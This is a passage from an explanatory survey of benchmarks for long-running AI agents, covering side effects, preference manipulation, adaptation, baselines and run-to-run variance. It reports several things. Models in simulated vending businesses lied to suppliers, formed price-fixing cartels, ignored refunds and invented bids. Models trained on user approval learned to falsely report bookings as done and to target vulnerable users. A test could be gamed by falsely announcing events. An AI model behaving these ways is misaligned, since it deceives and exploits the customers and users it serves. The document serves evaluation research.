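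The four models tested were stronger than those used to build the benchmark. On average they completed 95.1% of the 150 tasks, but only 37.0% without causing the harm. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate of safe completion, at 44.7%, and Claude Opus 4.8 the lowest, at 26.7%. Chen and colleagues kept only tasks on which some model had already caused the harm, so these rates don't represent everyday use. They do show that stronger models still cause the harm on tasks selected using weaker ones. Human reviewers judged 84% of a sample of 25 tasks to be fair tests of unintended harm, so some of the failures may come from flawed tasks.

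### Side effects that build up over time

Both benchmarks use short tasks. SABENCH stops an agent after 16 steps and excludes long-term planning and memory between sessions. A list of authorised changes also becomes impractical for a year of management, since nobody can write down in advance every order a shop should place. The owner can instead set standing limits, such as never emailing a customer who has asked not to be contacted, and the software can check each action against them.

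Whether an action breaks such a limit may depend on something the agent did weeks earlier. *LatentRiskBench* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 pairs of office workflows that end in the same action. The action is allowed in one workflow of each pair, but an earlier step makes it a violation in the other. For example, sending a promotional draft to an outside marketing platform is routine unless the agent has copied internal prices into the draft. A checker that saw only the final action caught 9% of the violations, while one that reconstructed the relevant facts from the earlier steps caught 96%.

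Cong and colleagues also examined four weeks of work by a marketing agent at an online retailer. The agent completed 92% of its tasks, and only 8% of its workflows had ended in a violation. But their measure of residual risk, the share of risky workflows in which a violation had not yet happened but still could, was 61%. Many unsent drafts contained restricted information. An evaluator who counted only actual harm at the end of the four weeks would have missed these.

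*Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) comes closer to measuring side effects over a long run. It tests whether an agent becomes less safe as it accumulates memories in ordinary use, for instance because notes about one patient turn up in work for another. It compares this agent with one that has no memory and receives the same stream of tasks. The total number of violations rose for both agents, partly because a running total can't fall. The tasks also changed along the way, so a rising total for the agent with memory would not on its own have proved that memory was to blame. The agent without memory serves the same purpose as an inaction baseline, separating the violations that memory adds from those the tasks would have caused anyway.

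None of these tests both follows a single manager for a simulated year and compares what happens to everyone around the business with a matched history, though the parts exist separately. CEO-Bench and similar simulators can run for long periods, event-based random numbers can produce the matched history, and SABENCH shows how to check actions against permissions.

### Changing the people a system serves

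A side effect on people can raise the score that is supposed to measure how well the system serves them. Suppose a film service earns a point whenever a viewer enjoys a recommendation. Viewers with broad tastes enjoy 60% of what it shows them. If months of recommendations narrow their tastes to car-chase films, which are easy to supply, they may enjoy 90%. The score has risen by half, although the viewers didn't ask for their tastes to change and the recommendations suit their original tastes no better than before.

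This is the performative problem from the second section, but here the data that respond are human preferences. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, studied when a learning system will take advantage of it. They gave learners a repeated choice between an action that gives more reward now and one that improves the next round. A learner designed to optimise only for the current round should always take the immediate reward. But when an outer program repeatedly copied the most successful learners, some came to favour the action that improved the next round. This happened without any instruction to influence the future, because the selection process rewarded learners that happened to do so.

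An evaluator who ranks agents by long-run score and deploys the winner is running a similar selection process. If some agents increase sales by flattering customers, choosing the top scorer may select one of them, even if no agent intended to use flattery that way.

Krueger and colleagues' remedy is to keep moving the learners between environments, so that none of them inherits the results of its own actions. That would defeat the purpose of a stewardship test, because an agent that hands its lake to someone else every month has no reason to leave any fish. The evaluator wants to remove the agent's incentive to manipulate the villagers while keeping its incentive to conserve the fish, but this remedy removes both.

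A more selective approach compares changes in users' preferences with a baseline. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, trained a model on users' past behaviour to predict how a new recommender would change what they like. They then penalised changes outside a range they considered safe, such as the way tastes would have drifted without the system. In simulations, recommenders with this penalty avoided manipulating users and still kept them engaged. The method applies an inaction baseline to people, so it can also penalise beneficial changes. If a good teacher changed what pupils enjoy reading, a penalty for departing from natural drift would count that as damage.

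*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines how to judge a system that can change people's preferences. Suppose an app turns someone who dislikes gambling into a keen gambler. The app has done harm by the person's original preferences but good by the new ones. Using the original preferences gives the sensible answer here, but by the same standard, a friend who taught that person to love opera would also have done harm. The paper compares eight ways of defining what a system should aim for when preferences can change. Each either permits influence that people would probably not want or makes the system too cautious to be useful. Evaluators can use a simulator to measure how far an agent has shifted its customers' preferences, but not to determine which shifts were acceptable.

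Language models can also learn to influence particular people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on approval from simulated users. A booking assistant learned to tell users that failed bookings had gone through, because users approved of good news. In other tests, where only 2% of the users were easy to manipulate, the model learned to recognise and manipulate those users while behaving properly with everyone else. Filtering the training data with another model helped in some settings but produced subtler manipulation in others.

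An agent's targeting of vulnerable customers is easy to miss in an average. If 2% of customers are vulnerable, a test with 50 randomly chosen customers has a 36% chance of including none of them, and even one bad case would barely change the mean satisfaction score. Evaluators therefore need to include vulnerable customers deliberately and report their results separately.

The users in that experiment were simulated, and a language model playing a customer may be easier to fool than a person. But a milder problem occurred in a real product in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become excessively flattering. The company concluded that an added training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had weakened the signals that previously limited flattery.

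Most simulated businesses can't reveal this kind of influence. In AutoVend, for example, the agent can't change how sensitive customers are to price. A test for manipulation needs customers whose preferences can change, a record of what they wanted at the start, and a matched run showing how those preferences would have developed under another manager.

### Lies and price-fixing in simulated businesses

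Simulated businesses reveal more ordinary kinds of misconduct. The agent in Vending-Bench 2 is told that only its bank balance at the end of the year counts, and customers, suppliers and competitors affect its score only through that balance.

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes how Claude Fable 5 behaved under these instructions. The model falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price. It also planned to make a competitor dependent on it for stock so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. In five runs of the Arena, where it competed with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, it was the only model to propose fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did.

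In the company's internal business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. With so few runs, two equally collusive models would show a gap at least this large about 10% of the time. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more opportunities to collude. But even after adjusting for the number of emails, it sent emails about coordinating at more than twice the rate of Opus 4.8.

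Fable 5 cheated but still finished behind both competitors in the Arena and below Claude Opus 4.7 in the solo test. An agent's score, whether high or low, therefore doesn't show how well it behaved. In an earlier post, *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, Andon Labs reported that Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview formed cartels, lied about paying refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Of these behaviours, Opus 4.8 showed only price-fixing, and less often.

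Later models behaved similarly. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 set a new record while inventing supplier bids, breaking truces and ignoring refund requests. In a contest between Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, the agents began to coordinate prices once they learned their machines would be on the same street. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it.

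An agent's final balance doesn't show whether its profit came at customers' expense. Suppose two agents run vending machines that together sell 100 drinks a day at $1.50. Each drink costs the agents $1, so their combined daily profit is $50. If they agree to charge $2.50 and sales fall to 80, their profit rises to $120. The remaining customers pay $80 a day more in total, and 20 people go without. An evaluator who checks only the balances would see this as better management, and would need to record what customers paid to see that the extra $70 came from them.

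How well this result applies to real businesses depends partly on what the agent believed. Fable 5 remarked that it could skip a refund because the customers were part of the simulation. An agent that reasons like this might treat real customers better. But Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to get it to, so knowing that nobody would be hurt didn't remove every limit. Andon Labs speculates that the model's limits depend on how easily someone could detect the behaviour, not on how much harm it does, and warns against reading too much into one evaluation. Trials with real money can test whether agents behave the same way.

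The instructions may also account for some of the misconduct. An agent told that only the balance counts could take that as permission to break the law. Evaluators could rerun the same seeds with one added sentence about obeying the law to see how much of the misconduct disappears. Some misconduct also depends on the other companies in the market. *CoffeeBench* (2026), which puts agents in charge of coffee farms, roasters and shops, examines misconduct that needs a willing partner. A model that proposes a cartel in every run will never form one if all its competitors refuse, so evaluators should count proposals as well as completed deals.

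Software can do some of this counting, because the simulator records what happened. If an agent tells a supplier about a cheaper quote, software can check whether any such quote reached the agent's inbox. It can also compare promised refunds with payments. Collusion is harder to catch when competitors raise their prices together without writing anything incriminating. In that case, the evaluator could rerun the same seeds with messages between competitors switched off and compare what customers paid with and without them.

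## Adapting when the system changes

An agent that manages an ongoing system has to respond to changes it did not cause. Suppliers close, rivals improve their products, and a software update moves a file that the agent opens every day. The agent has to notice the change, revise what it had learned without discarding what is still true, and keep behaving sensibly for months afterwards. It can be good at one of these and bad at another, and its final bank balance won't show which, so evaluators need to measure each separately.

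### What a late response costs

Suppose the lake gets warmer, and the fish left after each catch now multiply by 1.6 instead of doubling. The manager has always left 50 tonnes in the water and caught the rest. Those 50 tonnes now grow to only 80, so the same rule gives a catch of 30 tonnes. A manager who knew about the change would leave 62.5 tonnes, which grow to 100, and catch 37.5 tonnes every month. The table compares that manager with one who changes the rule in the fourth month.

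| Month after the change | Catch if the manager knows at once (tonnes) | Catch if the manager adapts in month 4 (tonnes) | Shortfall (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.5 | 50 | −12.5 |
| 2 | 37.5 | 30 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 37.5 | 30 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 37.5 | 17.5 | 20 |
| 5 | 37.5 | 37.5 | 0 |
| Total | 187.5 | 165 | 22.5 |

The recovery loss is the total shortfall between the change and full recovery, which is 22.5 tonnes here. Each further month of delay would add 7.5 tonnes. The late manager catches the most in the first month, when the old rule is already wrong, and the least in the fourth, because correcting the mistake means letting the lake refill. An evaluator who stopped counting after three months would find a loss of only 2.5 tonnes.

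Reacting too readily also causes losses. The manager's first evidence of the change is a stock of 80 tonnes instead of 100 in the second month, but a drought that killed 20 tonnes would look the same. After a drought, leaving 50 tonnes is still the best rule, so a manager who mistook the drought for a lasting change and began leaving 62.5 would lose 12.5 tonnes a month until switching back.

Reinforcement learning researchers have measured parts of adaptation for years. *NovelGym* (2024) measures how far performance drops from just before a change to just after it. *NovGrid* (2022) measures how long an agent takes to settle again and how well it then performs. In its example, a door that used to open with one key now needs another, and the agent takes about 300,000 steps to settle at a lower reward than before. None of these measures adds up the performance the agent loses while it adapts.

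Terms also vary between papers. A high "resilience" score is good in NovGrid, where it means how far an agent that has not yet adapted outperforms a random one. It is bad in *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), which uses the term for how far performance drops without adaptation.

### Noticing a change

Detection delay is the time between a change and the first alarm after it. It is hard to interpret without the number of false alarms and missed changes. In *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one detector raised almost no alarms, but it detected the change in only one run out of three, and did so very late. Settings that made another detector faster also produced many more false alarms.

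Language-model agents have no built-in alarm to show that they have detected a change, so evaluators judge this from what the agents write and do. *AdaExploreBench* (2026) changes an environment's rules partway through and measures how often agents recognise the change. Gemini 3.8 Flash did so 64% of the time, GPT-6 Sol 48% and GPT-6 Luna 10%. Accuracy fell as soon as the rules changed, and no model fully regained it. Across the eight models tested, those that re-checked their earlier findings more often also recognised more changes, with a rank correlation of 0.86. Within a single model the correlation was only 0.37, so the correlation across models may partly reflect better models doing both more often.

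Checking matters because passive observation can't reveal some hidden changes, however much data the agent collects (*Diagnose, Recover, Certify*, 2026). Petersson described a similar problem in a 2026 talk about a real café run by a GPT model. The agent concluded that the café's opening hours were the best possible because there were no sales outside them, but the café had never been open at any other time. Staying open an hour later in the evening for a week would have cost some wages but shown whether customers came then.

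*NovPhy* (2023) observes that breaking an agent's usual method is a poor test of whether it notices change, because the failure makes the change obvious. A harder test leaves the old method working and adds a better one, such as a cheaper supplier that the agent will find only if it looks.

### Jobs that are mostly waiting

Much of management is waiting for something to happen. *SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents do this with 100 tasks on ten imitation websites, where emails arrive and share prices move on a fixed script. A typical task is to watch a jobs page and apply if a new role mentions a particular piece of software. The benchmark records whether the agent succeeds, how soon it reacts and how much computing it uses.

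In 20 of the tasks, the awaited event never happens, and the agent passes only if it is still watching when the test ends. Without these tasks, an agent that knew each test lasted ten minutes could wait nine and a half and then announce that the event had occurred. It would pass many tasks without watching anything, which is another end-of-run effect.

The researchers gave three models two ways of waiting. In the first, the model looked at the page again when a timer ran out. In the second, a small program checked the page every second and called the model only when the text had changed. The accompanying article, *SentinelBench, a Benchmark for Long-Running Monitoring Agents*, reports success rates ranging from 46% for GPT-4o with the timer to 75% for GPT-5.4 with the program.

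GPT-5.4 with the timer passed only 70% of the tasks in which nothing happened, while every other combination passed at least 95%. In the tasks it failed, it correctly reported that it had found nothing, but then stopped watching.

When Maldaner and colleagues lengthened the tasks to 40 minutes, GPT-5.4 completed 69 with the program and 56 with the timer. The typical cost per task was $0.48 with the program and $4.65 with the timer. Over a year of management, that difference could determine whether an owner can afford to have the agent watching. These tasks are still easier than many real ones, because the awaited condition stays in place once it occurs. In a real system, a slow agent could miss a temporary condition, such as a supplier's offer that expires at noon.

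### Revising what the agent has learned

An agent that notices a change may still leave the old information in its notes. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examines this with a benchmark called ReScopeBench, which has 352 tasks in 18 simulated applications, such as cinema booking and course registration. In each application, the agent works through 16 to 32 tasks in order, and something changes without notice one to three times, for a total of 26 changes across the benchmark.

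For example, the folder for deliveries might move while the rules for making them stay the same. One agent finds the new folder but leaves the old location in its notes. Another rewrites all its notes and leaves out the rules. A third corrects the location and keeps the rules. All three may complete the task and get the same score, so Huang and colleagues also grade the notes.

Every model goes through the tasks twice. It keeps its notes and history in one stream, while the software erases them after each task in the other. The difference between the two streams measures what saved experience is worth. For the notes, the researchers calculate how soon they are fully correct again:

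recovery timeliness = 100 × (*L* − *τ* + 1) / *L*.

Here *L* is the number of tasks from the first one the change affects until the next change or the end of the stream. *τ* is the first of these tasks after which the notes contain all the new facts and have kept the old ones that are still true. If *L* is 8 and the notes are first correct after the third task, the score is 75. If they are never correct, the score is 0.

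The table shows results for some of the 20 models, with every measure on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Task score without saved experience | Task score with it | Score on first task after a change | Updates recorded after that task | Recovery timeliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 25.9 | 81.1 | 50.4 | 37.6 | 78.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 25.9 | 77.5 | 42.1 | 29.4 | 74.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.9 | 75.0 | 46.8 | 33.3 | 72.9 |
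| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 25.7 | 72.5 | 40.5 | 33.5 | 65.1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 20.1 | 62.5 | 38.2 | 29.1 | 59.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1 | 15.0 | 12.4 | 12.9 | 22.9 |

Notes saved from past experience roughly tripled the scores of the leading models. The size of that gain depends on the study's limit on how much an agent could look up, which kept agents without notes from rediscovering everything each time. With a higher limit, notes would probably matter less.

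The agents were better at keeping correct notes than at updating outdated ones. Huang and colleagues examined 487 cases in which a model's notes had been right before a change. The notes contained 21% of the new facts after the first affected task and 65% after the fourth. Throughout, they retained about 90% of what was still true. Some of the delay is excusable, since an agent can't record a new fact until a task gives it a chance to find it.

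An agent may also investigate a change without recording what it learns. GPT-5.5 used more rounds of tool calls on the first task after a change than on the tasks before it, but it tried to update its notes slightly less often, so it had to work out the same things again later.

### When the tools change

*Δτ-Bench* (Qiao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) changes the agent's tools instead of the facts. It has 1,588 tasks in 42 fields of work, with 397 set aside for testing. The tools go through six versions. From one version to the next, some are renamed, split or merged, and the old ones may or may not remain available. Every task stays possible throughout, but the shortest way to do it can change.

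For each version, software finds the shortest sequence of tool calls that completes the task. An agent that completes the task scores the length of that sequence divided by the number of calls it made, up to a maximum of 1, and an agent that fails scores 0. For example, an agent that makes five calls when four would do scores 0.8. Qiao and colleagues average this score separately over tasks that have become shorter, to see whether agents find the shorter sequence, and over tasks that have become longer, to see whether agents recover when an old sequence stops working.

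The best combination, GPT-5.5 in Codex, completed 42.3% of the tasks. Much of the difficulty was in choosing tools. DeepSeek-V3.2 succeeded more often when the researchers showed it only the relevant tools from the current version. Giving it the ideal sequence of calls as well did not improve results further, so the remaining failures came mainly from using the right tools incorrectly.

All four automatic methods for writing saved procedures, which the paper calls skills, beat an agent with no skills on the first version of the tools. By the third version, two of the methods scored 0% on tasks whose shortest route had become longer, while the agent with no skills scored 11%, so a skill that names a missing tool can be worse than no skill.

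Qiao and colleagues then compared three ways of maintaining a library of skills as the tools changed.

| What happens to the library after each change | Success, DeepSeek-V3.2 | Success, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 33.9% | 39.6% |
| Rebuild it from the beginning | 34.6% | 39.0% |
| Update the affected parts | 36.8% | 40.8% |

Updating the affected parts did best with both models and used 30–40% fewer tokens on maintenance than rebuilding. The differences in success are small for a test of this size. The benchmark also passes any run that makes all the required changes, even if the agent makes unrequested changes too, so an agent that adapts to new tools but uses them carelessly could still pass.

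### How fast agents learn from experience

*EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's Seed research team, measured how performance improves while an agent works. It has 134 tasks, ranging from scientific analysis to games, and each gives the agent feedback for at least 12 hours. Averaged over all the tasks, the best score so far follows a log-sigmoid curve, which is S-shaped when time is on a logarithmic scale:

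*S*(*t*) = *S*ₘₐₓ / (1 + (*t*ₘᵢ𝒹 / *t*)^*β*).

*S*ₘₐₓ is the score's ceiling, *t*ₘᵢ𝒹 is the time the agent takes to reach half of it, and *β* is the steepness of the curve. With a ceiling of 60, a halfway time of two hours and a *β* of 1, the score is 30 after two hours, 40 after four and 48 after eight, so each doubling of the time adds less than the one before.

The researchers explain the shape by supposing that each part of a task an agent solves helps it solve others. Progress is slow at first because the agent has little to build on, and slow at the end because little is left to solve. The curve also fitted 28-hour runs on 80 tasks and 72-hour runs on 18. Other S-shaped curves fitted almost as well, so the evidence is stronger for the general shape than for this particular formula. Progress on a single task is much less smooth. In one 12-hour run, only 27 of the agent's 224 submissions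 noticeably improved its best score.

To compare models, the team chose 18 tasks on which all the models started at a similar level and measured their gain over two hours. That gain grew about eightfold between September 2025 and April 2026. Based on a trend line through the leading models, it doubles roughly every three months.

An agent that tries often enough can raise its best score through luck alone. To check for this, the team gave Claude Opus 4.8 12 hours on 17 tasks, either as one continuous run or as six separate two-hour runs. The continuous run reached an average of 43.0, while the best of the six shorter runs reached 36.1, so the agent was evidently using what it had learned earlier in the continuous run.

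EdgeBench measures learning in an environment that doesn't change. Its curve also can't fall, because it plots the best result so far. If an agent running a shop found the ideal price in March and abandoned it in April, the shop's April profits would depend on the new price, but a curve like EdgeBench's would still show the March result.

### A world that responds

The rivals in CEO-Bench act partly on a preset schedule and partly in response to the agent's improvements. If the agent has improved its product by 10 points, they raise customers' expectations by 2 to 5 points in response. Chen and colleagues reran the simulation using Claude Sonnet 4.6 with less responsive rivals, with rivals that only followed the schedule, and with no rivals. Weaker rivals generally made the task easier, and removing them made it much easier.

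Competition therefore accounts for a good part of the difficulty, at least for this model. But not all of that difficulty comes from having to adapt. Competition also makes the market more demanding, since without rivals a company could keep its customers with a mediocre product, even if the agent never changed its plan. An evaluator could separate the two effects by fixing customers' expectations at the average level they reach when rivals are present. The market would then be about as demanding, but it would no longer change.

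The transfer market in FM-Bench responds more directly to an agent's actions, since rejected bids push prices up. No model learned the sellers' hidden prices. Wang and colleagues report that Gemini 3.5 Flash made 73 offers for every player it signed, and that one model made 133 per signing on one seed. The agents' evidence went out of date as they collected it. An agent could have learned the useful lesson, that low opening bids are expensive, without knowing any price. Comparing offers per signing in a club's first five seasons with its last five would show whether an agent was learning this.

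### Notes and breakdowns in long runs

Wang and colleagues also measured how much vocabulary each agent's notebook in FM-Bench shared with the previous season's version, on a scale where identical wording scores 1 and a complete rewrite scores close to 0. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.91 because it kept adding entries and removed almost nothing, so current facts became hard to find among old ones. Claude Sonnet 5 (0.20) and Qwen 3.7 Max (0.23) rewrote so much each season that no plan lasted long enough to carry out. The winner, Claude Fable 5 (0.39), kept the outline of its strategy and updated the rest.

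These are plausible descriptions of bad note-keeping, but the measure doesn't predict results well. GPT-5.6 Sol still finished fourth in the solo track, and Claude Haiku 4.5 finished last with an unremarkable 0.31. Even a good note helps only if the agent acts on it. In the Arena, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote in year 10 that it should spend its idle cash on better players and wrote much the same in year 19, but it finished with about 2,100 million credits unspent.

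Agents in the first Vending-Bench, in early 2025, sometimes stopped functioning altogether. The usual cause, as in Claude 3.5 Sonnet's worst run, was that the agent assumed an order had arrived because the delivery date had come. Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of keeping its money and sent daily legal threats, with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second. For about 1,300 messages, an o3-mini agent described its tool calls in words instead of making them.

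Backlund and Petersson measured these breakdowns by the day sales stopped for good. They found almost no correlation (0.167 across nine models) between that day and the day the model's memory filled up. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's memory was full after 51 days on average, but its sales continued until day 102. In a separate test with GPT-4o mini, agents with a larger memory did worse.

*Beyond pass@1* (2026) uses entropy to measure the variety of an agent's recent tool calls and look for the start of a breakdown. An agent that uses four tools equally often has an entropy of 2 bits, while one that repeats a single call has an entropy of 0. This measure needs careful interpretation in management tasks, because an agent sensibly waiting for a delivery may also repeat one call for days.

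Breakdowns of this kind have largely disappeared among the best models. Andon Labs sees no sign that the leading models in Vending-Bench 2 decline over the year. The new version also provides better notes and reminders, which may explain part of the improvement. Recent failures are less dramatic, such as Opus 4.8 leaving cash unspent or GPT-5.6 skipping routine decisions in FromPitch2Board once it had more to manage.

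### Whether the tests measure adaptation

An agent can do well on several of these tests without adapting. In Δτ-Bench, an agent with no memory of earlier versions can score well by searching the current tools carefully. In ReScopeBench, a high task score may come from good notes about everything that did not change. Low scores are just as ambiguous, because an agent may know exactly what changed and still use the new tool incorrectly.

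A comparison run in which nothing changes would help show whether an agent is responding to a change in the system. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) gives an agent several tools that do the same job and silently changes which of them are reliable partway through a session. A second copy of the session continues without the change, so any difference in the agent's choices between the two copies is due to the change or to chance. Some models settled into a fixed routine within a few turns, while others kept varying their choices.

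Combining Ye's unchanged copy with the two streams in ReScopeBench would give four runs, with and without saved experience in both a stable and a changed world. Suppose experience raises an agent's score from 25 to 80 in the stable world, but only from 25 to 50 in the changed one. The change has then reduced the benefit of experience from 55 points to 25. If the experienced agent scored below 25 after the change, its old knowledge would be hurting its performance, as outdated skills did in Δτ-Bench.

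A fifth run could show whether the agent failed to notice the change or failed to revise its notes. The evaluator would repeat the run in which the system changes, but tell the agent at the moment of the change that something is different. If the agent then recovers quickly, it had failed to notice, and its owner could help by sending it alerts. Alerts won't solve the problem if the agent still follows its old notes after being told.

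## Reference rules and repeated runs

Claude Opus 4.8 scored 75.0 in the solo track of FM-Bench. Running a football club has no answer key, so this score means little without other players' scores in the same world. Evaluators therefore compare it with the scores of reference rules, which are simple players such as scripts. Even with good reference rules, a single long run can mislead, because the same agent may succeed on one attempt and go bankrupt on the next.

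### What each player adds

Wang and colleagues put four reference rules and six people through the same 20 simulated years as the models.

| Player | How it plays | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Makes arbitrary bids and picks arbitrary tactics | −17.2 |
| Idle | Never acts | −0.9 |
| Scripted | Follows fixed rules for a careful club | 17.1 |
| Best of six people | Had never played before | 74.6 |
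| Claude Opus 4.8 | | 75.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | | 90.9 |
| All-knowing | Follows fixed rules but can read hidden information | 95.5 |

The idle player measures what happens to a club without a manager, the same comparison that side-effect measures use. The random player did worse, so FM-Bench doesn't reward activity for its own sake. Had it beaten the idle player, part of every agent's score might have come from just being busy. The scripted player gives an idea of how far routine good practice goes without judgement. (The order of these rules is partly by design, since Wang and colleagues tuned the scoring weights to produce it.)

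The all-knowing player is a script that is given every footballer's true ability and the lowest price each seller will accept. Fable 5 scored within five points of it without that information. The script may not make the best use of this information, so a higher score is possible. Wang and colleagues estimate that no run could score above about 145.

CEO-Bench instead has a calculated maximum of $2.2 billion. Chen and colleagues added up the revenue from winning and keeping all 26 customer groups, subtracted the costs, and roughly halved the result to allow for practical difficulties. Fable 5's best run earned 0.6% of this maximum, but that percentage is hard to interpret because nobody has shown that any player could come near the estimate.

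### Two scripts with opposite results

In CEO-Bench, a simple script finished with $15.76 million, more than any model. In FM-Bench, the random, idle and scripted players failed in 7 of their 9 runs, while every model finished. Models therefore look worse than a fixed rule in the first benchmark and far better in the second, but much of this difference comes from how the researchers chose the scripts.

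The CEO-Bench script sells to one customer group at fixed prices. It spends $6,000 a day on improving the product for that group and $750 a day on advertising to it, and stops this spending if cash falls to $100,000. Chen and colleagues chose these settings by testing every combination of two price lists, two choices of customers, three spending levels and two cash limits. They ran all 24 combinations for the full 500 days, using the same seed on which they tested the models, and kept the best. The script therefore benefits from 24 runs through the same 500 days that the models faced. It also looks up the best advertising channel in a table that the agents can't see.

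Tuning on the test conditions can greatly inflate a result. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), coding agents improved a program by tuning it on one year, and their gains shrank by two thirds on a later year. The CEO-Bench script might lose a smaller or larger share of its result. Running it on a hundred new seeds would show how much, and would cost little because the script makes no calls to a language model.

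The script proves that a simple plan could earn $15.76 million in this market, so the models missed a real opportunity, but not that anyone could have picked that plan in advance. Three models have since beaten the same script, in the June results that The Decoder reported.

Wang and colleagues wrote their football script by hand. It keeps wages below 60% of revenue, sells players over 32, rests tired players and invests when the club has plenty of cash. These rules are sensible, but a script with a different wage limit or selling age might have scored much higher. The script's low score is therefore weak evidence that no simple rule can manage a club.

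The two tests also handle failure differently. A CEO-Bench run ends at the first bankruptcy, but FM-Bench lets a manager who has been fired or gone insolvent restart up to three times, with a lower score each time. One small model was fired in every FM-Bench run.

A script can also be too easy to beat. The one in YC-Bench always takes the best-paid job and assigns the whole staff to it without checking the client's record, so it has no defence against dishonest clients. He et al. say a language model should be able to beat it. An evaluator could make the comparison fairer by taking a script that uses only information the agents can see, tuning it on one set of seeds, then freezing it and running it against the agents on another set. Reporting the untuned script's score as well would show how much of the result came from tuning.

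### People playing for the first time

Four of the six people in FM-Bench used up their restarts and were eliminated between about year 8 and year 12. All four scored below the hand-written script's average. The other two finished. One played for ten hours and scored 74.6, about the same as Gemini 3.5 Flash, and the other played for four hours and scored 60.0.

The models look good in comparison with these players, who were beginners. One clicked through the early decisions because nothing bad seemed to happen, and the losses came seasons later. An owner deciding whether to replace a manager needs a comparison with someone experienced, or at least with someone on a third or fourth attempt. Six people on one seed are also too few to estimate how often beginners fail. Four failures in six are compatible with a true failure rate from 22% to 96%.

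The players were more useful as a check on the game itself. They complained about the difficulties the designers had intended, such as hidden prices and not knowing which decision had caused a bad season, without knowing that these were intentional. Unlike the models, one player worked out a permanent rule for contracts, and another used a language model to build a tool that displayed information the game left implicit. Wang and colleagues suggest testing people and agents together.

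### Why the same agent gets such different results

The effects of luck early in a run have more time to grow. Suppose a shop reinvests all its profit and grows by 5% a week. A lucky sale that brings in an extra $100 in the first week adds about $1,200 by the end of the year, while the same sale in the last week adds $100. In FM-Bench, the gap between the best and worst models on one seed grew from 17 points after five years to 37 after twenty. However, the rankings after five years only weakly predicted the rankings after twenty, with a correlation of 0.19.

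Bankruptcy makes the differences larger still, because a small difference in luck or judgement can separate a very good result from a total failure. A company whose cash falls to $1 on day 190 may recover and earn millions, while one whose cash falls to −$1 is bankrupt and its run ends.

Scores on ordinary agent tests also vary between runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench problems and found that an agent's single-run score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the models to choose their most likely words did not remove the variation. But a SWE-bench score averages hundreds of separate problems, which cancels out much of the luck, while a 500-day run of a company produces only one result.

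### Reporting the best of three

Whether GPT-5.6 Sol or Qwen 3.7 Max did better in CEO-Bench depends on how the evaluator summarises their three runs. The table counts a bankruptcy as zero.

| Summary of three runs | GPT-5.6 Sol | Qwen 3.7 Max |
|---|---|---|
| Best | $11.31 million | $0.37 million |
| Mean | $3.77 million | At most $0.37 million |
| Median | $0 | Above $0 |
| Bankruptcies | 2 | 0 |

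Chen and colleagues rank models by their best run, which shows what a model is capable of. The owner of a real company gets only one run and can't discard a bankruptcy. If an agent has a one-in-three chance of success on each attempt, at least one of three attempts succeeds 70% of the time, but all three succeed only 4% of the time. Bjarnason and colleagues recommend reporting both figures, as optimistic and pessimistic bounds. *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation* (2026) found a substantial gap between them in a document-search system already in use at a company.

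The mean also has a weakness, because it can be far from every actual result. None of Sol's runs ended anywhere near its mean of $3.77 million. Andon Labs lets readers of its Vending-Bench 2 leaderboard switch to the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n results. For four runs of $10,000 and one of $100, the ordinary mean is $8,020 and the geometric mean is about $3,980, because one very bad run lowers the geometric mean much more. With only three or five runs, evaluators can print every result.

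The leaderboard also gives a margin for each average. The margin is ±$2,094 for Claude Opus 5, in second place, and ±$1,181 for Claude Opus 4.7, in third. Their averages differ by $245, which is far too small a gap to show which model is better.

### What three runs can rule out

Three CEO-Bench models, including Qwen 3.7 Max, never went bankrupt. If a model's true chance of failing is *p*, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

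(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For three runs this gives 63%. A model that fails more often than it succeeds could easily have a perfect record after three attempts.

| Runs without a failure | Highest compatible failure rate (one-sided 95% bound) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 299 | 1% |

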